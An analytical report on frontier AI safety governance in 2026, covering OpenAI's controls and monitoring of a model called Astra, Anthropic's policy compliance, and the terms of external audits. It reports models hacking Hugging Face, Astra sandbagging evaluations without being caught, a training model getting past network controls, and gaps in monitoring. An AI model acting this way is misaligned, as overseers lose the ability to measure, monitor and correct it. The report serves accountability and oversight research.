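The new controls isolated Astra from the internet and other internal systems. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had previously missed some training and test runs in which models used tools. Automated monitors now checked Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they were expected to pause the work. A model could therefore continue for about an hour after detection, which is a long time for an automated attack.

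Monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not continue their work until it met the requirements, however long that took.

Meanwhile, OpenAI kept testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary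 user account. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI justified the release with evidence that its safeguards worked. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where users tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol targeted surrounding security systems in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. But the *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on evaluations without being caught. This makes later threshold decisions less reliable, because a low score might only reflect deliberate underperformance.

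OpenAI acted on the trigger quickly, introducing the controls 25 days before it confirmed the Critical rating. Waiting for confirmation would have left Astra under weaker security for most of August. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own framework, because it continued smaller-scale development instead of halting completely. The rating was still unconfirmed in August, however, and the new controls could count as the Critical standard that the framework lacked. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not do so. Outsiders therefore had no advance written standard for judging the August controls.

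The Hugging Face incident exposed a bigger problem with the threshold, because the evaluation itself became dangerous before it produced the result that was supposed to trigger the protections. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when its models hacked Hugging Face, so its strictest development rules did not yet apply. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

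OpenAI has changed its practices faster than its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework that would require this.

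On 20 September a model in training got around OpenAI's network controls and gained limited internet access. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI described its current safeguards in November, but by early December it had apparently not published a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

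### Anthropic's review of its first year

Anthropic published a review of its own compliance in October 2024, after a year under its first policy. It reported the three-day delay, the one domain whose tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and two other shortfalls. Staff had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy without first changing the policy, as was arguably required. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic concluded that these shortfalls all posed minimal risk.

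The missing elicitation was potentially much more serious than the delay. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it increases by less than 2% in three days, whereas allowing 12 attempts instead of one can raise a success rate from 20% to 93%. Anthropic had disclosed the gaps in its internal report and thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model.

Anthropic doubled the time limit to six months, and at the same time clarified how to measure the interval and resolved the ambiguity about replacing tests. It did not excuse the missing elicitation, and it began to track such gaps systematically.

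On a favourable reading, this is how a new policy should develop. Anthropic looked for its own failures and published them. The three extra days had allowed staff to improve the tests, which fits its complaint that the old limit led to rushed work. Anthropic also didn't blame only the rules, and concluded that it needed to track compliance better.

A critic would point out that Anthropic broke a rule by missing a deadline by three days, judged the breach harmless and then doubled the time allowed from three months to six. A three-day delay is weak evidence that staff need three more months. Anthropic could have hired more testers instead, or allowed short extensions if it published the reason.

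The favourable reading is reasonable for the time limit, because Anthropic kept its fourfold compute trigger as a second protection. It is less convincing for the buffer, because Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin without replacing it with another number, even though it warned in the same review that numerical predictions might become necessary if capabilities stopped improving smoothly.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

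OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity led to a dispute within days of the model's release in February 2026. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. If the allegation is true, OpenAI may have broken California's SB 53, which makes published frameworks binding. Nolan reported that the penalties could run into millions of dollars (*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026).

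The disagreement is about one table in the Preparedness Framework. The safeguards column requires OpenAI to protect against misalignment before it deploys a High cybersecurity model on a large scale inside the company, with no further conditions. The neighbouring risk column mentions models that combine cyber skills with "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

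OpenAI said that the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model has both abilities. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, either in indirect tests or in the judgement of OpenAI's experts, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The company said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

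Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

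The framework's text favors the complaint, since the condition OpenAI relies on is missing from the column that lists what the company must do. OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. It assumed that the model was High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because indirect tests had not shown it. Yet one of the cyber abilities OpenAI could not rule out was automating an attack from start to finish, which is close to the framework's example of long-range autonomy.

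OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by writing a Safeguards Report on misalignment. The framework allows such a report to argue that a model lacks autonomy, so the company could have presented its evidence there and let the Safety Advisory Group judge it. None of this shows that the model was dangerous, and no court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

### Signs that outsiders can check

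People outside a company can rarely watch an evaluation, but they can compare dates and documents. The simplest check is whether the company released a model before publishing the report on its capabilities and safeguards. If it did, either the evaluation was late or the public could not judge it in time. GPT-5.3-Codex passes this check because OpenAI published its system card in the week of the release.

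The check does not cover use inside the company. OpenAI announced Astra's mathematical results five days before it announced that the model might be Critical. It called the August tests its "latest", so there may have been earlier ones, and an outsider can fairly ask what those showed and when.

A report can also describe a different version of a model from the one released. In April 2025, unnamed sources alleged that OpenAI ran many of its safety tests on earlier versions, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI denied compromising on safety. Readers could check such claims if every report identified the exact version tested and listed any later changes.

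A statement that a threshold "cannot be ruled out" is harder to interpret. It can mean that the developer is being careful, as when OpenAI restricted Astra before it had proof. It can also mean that the tests have become too easy, and a perfect score like Astra's on ExploitBench is a reason to suspect this. The phrase is more worrying if the developer repeats it for model after model without introducing a harder test, or does not follow it with stronger safeguards.

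Changes to a company's rules are easiest to trace when it keeps old versions online. Anthropic does this and marks the changes in most of its updates, which helps because it issued four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026. A change made soon after a missed requirement may still be an improvement, but it is more suspect if it makes the company's earlier conduct compliant or if the company didn't announce it before needing it. OpenAI's clarification for GPT-5.3-Codex does badly on both counts, since it made an apparent breach compliant and appeared with the release.

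## Commissioning an external assessment

Outsiders cannot judge whether an evaluation was sound from published dates and documents alone. They need to see much of what the company's staff saw, and the company has to give them access. It usually does so under a private contract, whose terms largely determine how reliable the findings are.

### Four kinds of assessment

"External assessment" can mean testing a model, reviewing a risk report, checking whether a company followed its own procedures, or auditing the whole organisation.

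In model testing, outsiders run their own experiments. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams tested GPT-5 for long-running autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. In July 2026 Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage and compared it with pre-release versions, according to its *Scheming research*. These tests show what one version of a model did under certain conditions. They can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are weaker evidence that it lacks one. They also cannot show what the company will do with the model afterwards.

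In a risk report review, outsiders read the company's written case and judge whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A review like this can expose weak reasoning, but it can't establish that the evidence is true or complete, because the company wrote the report and chose what to include.

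A procedural review checks only whether the company followed its framework. Anthropic's yearly external review is procedural and doesn't assess whether the outcomes were good. The reviewer might check that a risk report came out within six months and that the board received it. A company with weak rules could pass every year while its models became more dangerous.

An organisational audit covers the company as a whole, including models it hasn't released, its computing hardware, its security and the way it makes decisions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that only this kind of assessment can support a confident conclusion about a company's overall risk. They describe four ways in which a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the whole, and Heron can illustrate each of them:

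- The public version of Heron is safe, but the company's own scientists use a version without the pathogen filter.
- Assessors approve Heron on Monday, and on Tuesday the developer connects it to a program for designing DNA.
- Heron refuses to explain a whole dangerous procedure, but a user gets it in harmless-looking pieces from ten separate chats.
- The chat service is well protected, but a thief can copy Heron's weights from a poorly secured server.

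An audit also needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science is not yet advanced enough to support current talk of "auditing". Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor could confirm that a company ran all its alignment tests and still not know whether those tests measure alignment.

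Some projects combine several kinds of assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI in their own work. METR tested the models and then assessed the companies.

### What starts an assessment

Companies often bring in testers shortly before a release, which leaves out models they use only internally. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report as a periodic exercise, regardless of what the companies are releasing.

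Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a full external review if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, asks for one. Otherwise, it requires a review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if the cuts would prevent readers from meaningfully assessing whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can make that judgement, and the 200 or more employees who see the full report can object if they think the public version omits too much.

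Requiring both conditions makes some sense, because anyone can criticise a report that Anthropic publishes in full. The weakness is the definition of "highly capable", which covers only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model like Heron might help a novice make a biological weapon without crossing that threshold. Its developer could then redact most of the report without triggering a compulsory review.

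It is also unclear whether the rule now applies to Anthropic's models. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, but the announcement relied on forecasts about future models. It could therefore still argue that no model in its next report, due by February 2027, is highly capable. So far Anthropic has done more than the rule requires, as METR has reviewed several of its reports.

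### Choosing the assessors

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must choose reviewers who know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people can have a relative, partner or housemate at the company. The Trust has had to approve the choice since April 2026.

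Even so, the company draws up the list. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry in either direction, and suggest an accreditation scheme and a body to inspect the auditors.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Embedded assessors are outsiders who work inside a company with access closer to that of its own staff. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Such screening is normal for anyone who will handle secrets, but it would be more reassuring if OpenAI had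 to give a reason for each rejection. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites such approval rights as one of its main reasons for doubting the programme. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

Goodfire is the least like an auditor. It studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz is glad OpenAI is getting the help but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

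METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can compare them, but each company has reason to fear that its secrets will reach the other. In the autumn negotiations, companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A ban would limit companies' choice of evaluators when few people know how to do this work. METR instead keeps its team at Anthropic separate, so that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see what the team sees (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*).

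### What they may see

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could send prompts to a model and read the answers. Many had no more access than an ordinary customer. An assessor with black-box access can show that Heron gives dangerous advice, but can't tell whether a refusal means that Heron lacks the knowledge or that the filter caught the question. That requires a version without the filter. An assessor who wants to find out whether a model behaves differently when it detects no test needs records of its ordinary work and, ideally, its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

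In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for METR. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space, and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data or legally privileged material. By default, they can't see model architecture either, though Anthropic says it will generally share this information, after internal approval, when it really matters to an assessment. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

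OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September, but the arrangements announced in November fall well short of that. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. None of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI has approved a list of employees for Apollo to talk to. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews matter because employees point out what assessors have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

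The limits on talking to staff may matter more than the limits on files, because documents contain only what staff chose to write down, and assessors can't ask for a file about a problem they don't know exists. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may have made other employees more cautious with assessors.

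OpenAI also limits what each assessor examines. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can choose what to search for there. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are unusually precise, which partly answers Cotra's objection. But as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

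### How long they have, and who pays

Anthropic sends a risk report to its external reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report and any plans that depend on it, so the reviewers can influence the next decision more easily than the current one. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, and that it may require this later.

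The embedded assessments last longer. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI from early December, and Apollo has six people there for four months. More time allows deeper work, but if effective compute grows ninefold a year, it would double during Apollo's stay. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding come with the conditions under which it holds, and lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

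Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and office space. Refusing a fee removes one reason to be lenient with the company. But Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, whose details aren't settled, and any assessor who depends on a company for future access has some reason to stay on good terms with it. Companies could reduce this problem by promising the later access in advance, whatever the first report concludes. Brundage and colleagues also want assessors to disclose all their financial ties, and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

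### What they may publish

Publication has been the hardest term to agree on. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

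The facts that matter most for judging risk are often trade secrets. For example, the amount of computing power used to train a model helps to show how advanced the model is, and competitors would like to know it.

Anthropic sorts external evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, so its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August report offers weaker assurance than its expertise could support. If Anthropic withheld approval, readers might never learn that a critical review existed. Anthropic has said it will consider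 giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | More limited | Anthropic must approve |
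| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Redactions, and a special rule for what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw chains of thought | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |
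| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Internal models and systems | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

A special rule bars Apollo from publishing anything it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI against rumours, but when a worried employee speaks to Apollo, the public may learn only that something was left out.

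The restriction on Transluce is more serious. Internal models can be a company's most capable, and the public will learn nothing directly from Transluce's tests of them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete findings. Transluce can take disputes to the committee and will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. That list may be as useful as the findings, because readers can use it to judge how far to trust those findings.

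Redactions are less harmful when the assessor can describe their effect. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect Apollo's conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. In a full review under Anthropic's policy, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They then state publicly whether they accept Anthropic's reasons for the redactions, whether the redactions are fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether any of them hide the basis for a disagreement.

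A company can also weaken a finding by delaying it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors also provide for "responsible disclosure periods". A delay is clearly right when the finding is a security hole that attackers could use. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a risk report was misleading, since readers may be relying on it in the meantime. A fixed maximum delay, with a public notice if the company asks for longer, would deal with both cases.

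### Levels of assurance

Because these terms vary so much, two reports that are both called audits can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference. Each level describes how confident readers can be in the auditor's conclusion, whether or not it favors the company.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. This was the highest level of auditing in practice at the end of 2025, and METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report on sabotage was one of the first examples. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI.

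AAL-2, the proposed near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to see more non-public information than at AAL-1, rely less on the company's word, and look more broadly at risks across the organisation. At AAL-3 auditors take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

Nobody can yet audit a company at either of the top two levels. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to know, among other things, what all of the company's computing hardware was doing, because otherwise the company could hide a whole training run. This would require new technology, such as ways to analyse sensitive records without revealing them to the auditor.

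METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, because it combines deep access with a broad remit. The assessments at OpenAI are harder to classify. Apollo and Transluce will see more than most outsiders ever have, but they will examine narrow subjects, and OpenAI has a large say in which material and people they can access. Readers may get well-supported conclusions about those subjects but learn little about the company as a whole.

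The level also depends on whether the company can end the arrangement. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

### Legal duties and public pledges

The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified, independent evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory can skip the independent tests for a given risk in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process, with respect to that risk. The second is when the signatory looked for qualified evaluators early on, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty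 when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exemptions are reasonable, but each has a weakness. The company itself first judges whether a new model is more dangerous than an old one, which an independent test is partly supposed to establish. And because few organisations can do the testing, a company that offered poor terms might truthfully report that no qualified evaluator had accepted. The duty also covers only model testing, so a company could meet it without anyone auditing the company itself.

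Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual deadline is easy to enforce, but a year is a long time between audits given the pace of AI development.

The US federal government relies on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). A company with doubts about its model can therefore decline to take part. Government testers don't depend on AI companies for income, and some can use classified knowledge about weapons. In earlier trials with the US and British government institutes, companies allowed deeper access than most private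 evaluators received, including to chains of thought and internal documents.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control they agreed to: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee everything. The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method.

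The original text had no deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", in the White House's words (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

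This order is awkward because each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would check. The auditor could usefully help to make those standards testable, but would then be less independent when assessing them. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, however little the contract allowed the auditor to see.

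OpenAI has linked its embedded assessments to the accord (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Whether the four assessments satisfy the accord depends on how one reads the third layer. They will test only some of OpenAI's controls and monitoring, and nobody outside the company is responsible for deciding whether that is enough.

### A specification for Heron

Suppose Heron's developer wants to tell the public that its filter stops novices from getting detailed instructions for making a pathogen. The developer commissions outside biologists to check this claim.

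They begin by turning the claim into a number, such as "fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeeds". If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 failed attempts, the biologists can say only that the success rate is probably below 1%, while 3,000 failed attempts would let them say it is probably below 0.1%. The difference matters because a persistent attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate is 1%, but about a 10% chance if it is 0.1%.

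| Term | Specification | Effect of a weaker term |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Before release, after any major new tool, and every six months | With a test only before release, the conclusion lapses once Heron gets the DNA design program |
| Assessors | The biologists choose their own team; the developer can reject someone only for a stated security or conflict reason | The developer could keep out its most skilled critics, and a failure to break the filter would mean less |
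| Access | The released version, a version without the filter, and the filter's logs | With the public chat alone, nobody could tell a strong filter from an ignorant model |
| Time | Six weeks, enough for 3,000 attempts | One week and 300 attempts would raise the upper limit from 0.1% to 1% |
| Payment | A fixed fee in advance, with access to the next version guaranteed | The biologists might soften their findings to get invited back |
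| Publication | Within 30 days of the developer receiving the draft; it can cut only details that would help an attacker, and the report marks each cut | The developer could publish good results and bury bad ones |

The biologists' access and number of attempts determine what they can find out, but whether a reader should believe them depends on the terms for selection, payment and publication. If the developer could veto publication, for example, a favourable report would be weak evidence even after 3,000 careful attempts, because readers would not know how many unfavourable reports the developer had suppressed.

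The formula also assumes that the attempts resemble those of real attackers. Blocking three thousand versions of the same clumsy question would be almost no evidence that the filter can block a clever one. The biologists should therefore use a wide range of realistic methods for most of their attempts, and separately give a few experts several days to break the filter by any means they like. If the experts succeed even once with a method a novice could copy, the developer can't make its claim, regardless of the other results.

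This assessment covers only one filter on one model, so the biologists could not tell the public whether a thief might copy Heron's weights or whether employees use a version without the filter. To support a claim that the company as a whole keeps the risk low, auditors would need to be able to inspect its servers, records and other models, and to talk privately to any of its staff.

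## What external assessors have found and what limited them

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence for it was poor. One of its reviews earlier that year had reached a similar result. In both reviews, METR found weaknesses that most readers of the public reports could not have found.

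### A low risk with weak evidence

Anthropic's case covered its models as of 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic argued that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, and that it would very probably have noticed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. It also argued that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

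Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept all its conclusions.

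The assessors' best guess was that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

The argument that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe gets weaker as models improve. The review appeared on 20 October, three months after the date it covered, and Anthropic was already working on newer models. Once a model is capable enough, the argument for its safety has to rest on alignment and safeguards, where Jurkovic and colleagues found much less to rely on.

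A reassuring review means little if it would probably have been reassuring anyway. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's models are highly dangerous. The assessors would reach a reassuring verdict 95% of the time if the models were safe, and 60% of the time if they were dangerous. After a reassuring verdict, the chance of danger is still

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

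If the assessors missed the danger only 10% of the time, the same verdict would reduce the chance to less than 3%.

After reading examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version did admit to gaps. According to the technology blog ai.rud.is (2026), about half of the text that Anthropic's agents process passes through one of its monitors at some point, and researchers read about 50 flagged records a week by hand. Anthropic also disclosed that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring, but omitted the details from the public report so that they would not end up in search engines or training data. This precaution is sensible, but readers of the public version can't tell how serious the gaps are.

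A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Changes are harder to trace to the October review. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, but announced this five days before the review came out.

### Mistakes in earlier risk reports

In its February risk report, Anthropic used a survey of its staff about how they used Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence that the model could not automate research. METR's review found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) also objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and cited its own earlier research showing that answers to such surveys are badly calibrated. More importantly, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of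 it.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. The lack of public reports is evidence only for models that the public can use, because nobody outside the company could make such a report about a model kept inside it.

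Anthropic responded by preparing changes to its report. METR therefore published two reviews, one of the report as first received and one that took the expected changes into account, and advised readers to use the first. In March, METR (2026) had also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, the original of 11 February and a revision received on 3 March.

Publishing both reviews shows readers how good the company's work was before anyone checked it, which is the best guide to the quality of the reports that nobody checks. If the company corrects its report during the review and the assessor publishes only a verdict on the final version, readers learn only that the assessor found the corrected report sound.

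### What deeper access revealed

METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving went much further than these reviews. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

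With the extra access, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, compared with Anthropic's published estimate of 1.7. The difference came from new models that Anthropic had not released (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). METR also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Some of the assessors apparently changed their minds too. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

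Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers could see little of what had persuaded METR. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

This falls well short of the standard that METR researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in September. Cotra argues that outsiders should only have to trust that assessors are not lying, and should be able to judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves. Publishing the evidence would let other companies copy good safety practices and let independent scientists join the debate. It would also make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly assessor, since anyone could see if the investigation had been thin.

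Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The second reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up progress would increase the danger that METR was studying. But it doesn't apply equally to everything a company might want to hide. In its pilot study of the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reported that, apart from some exceptions marked in the text, redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

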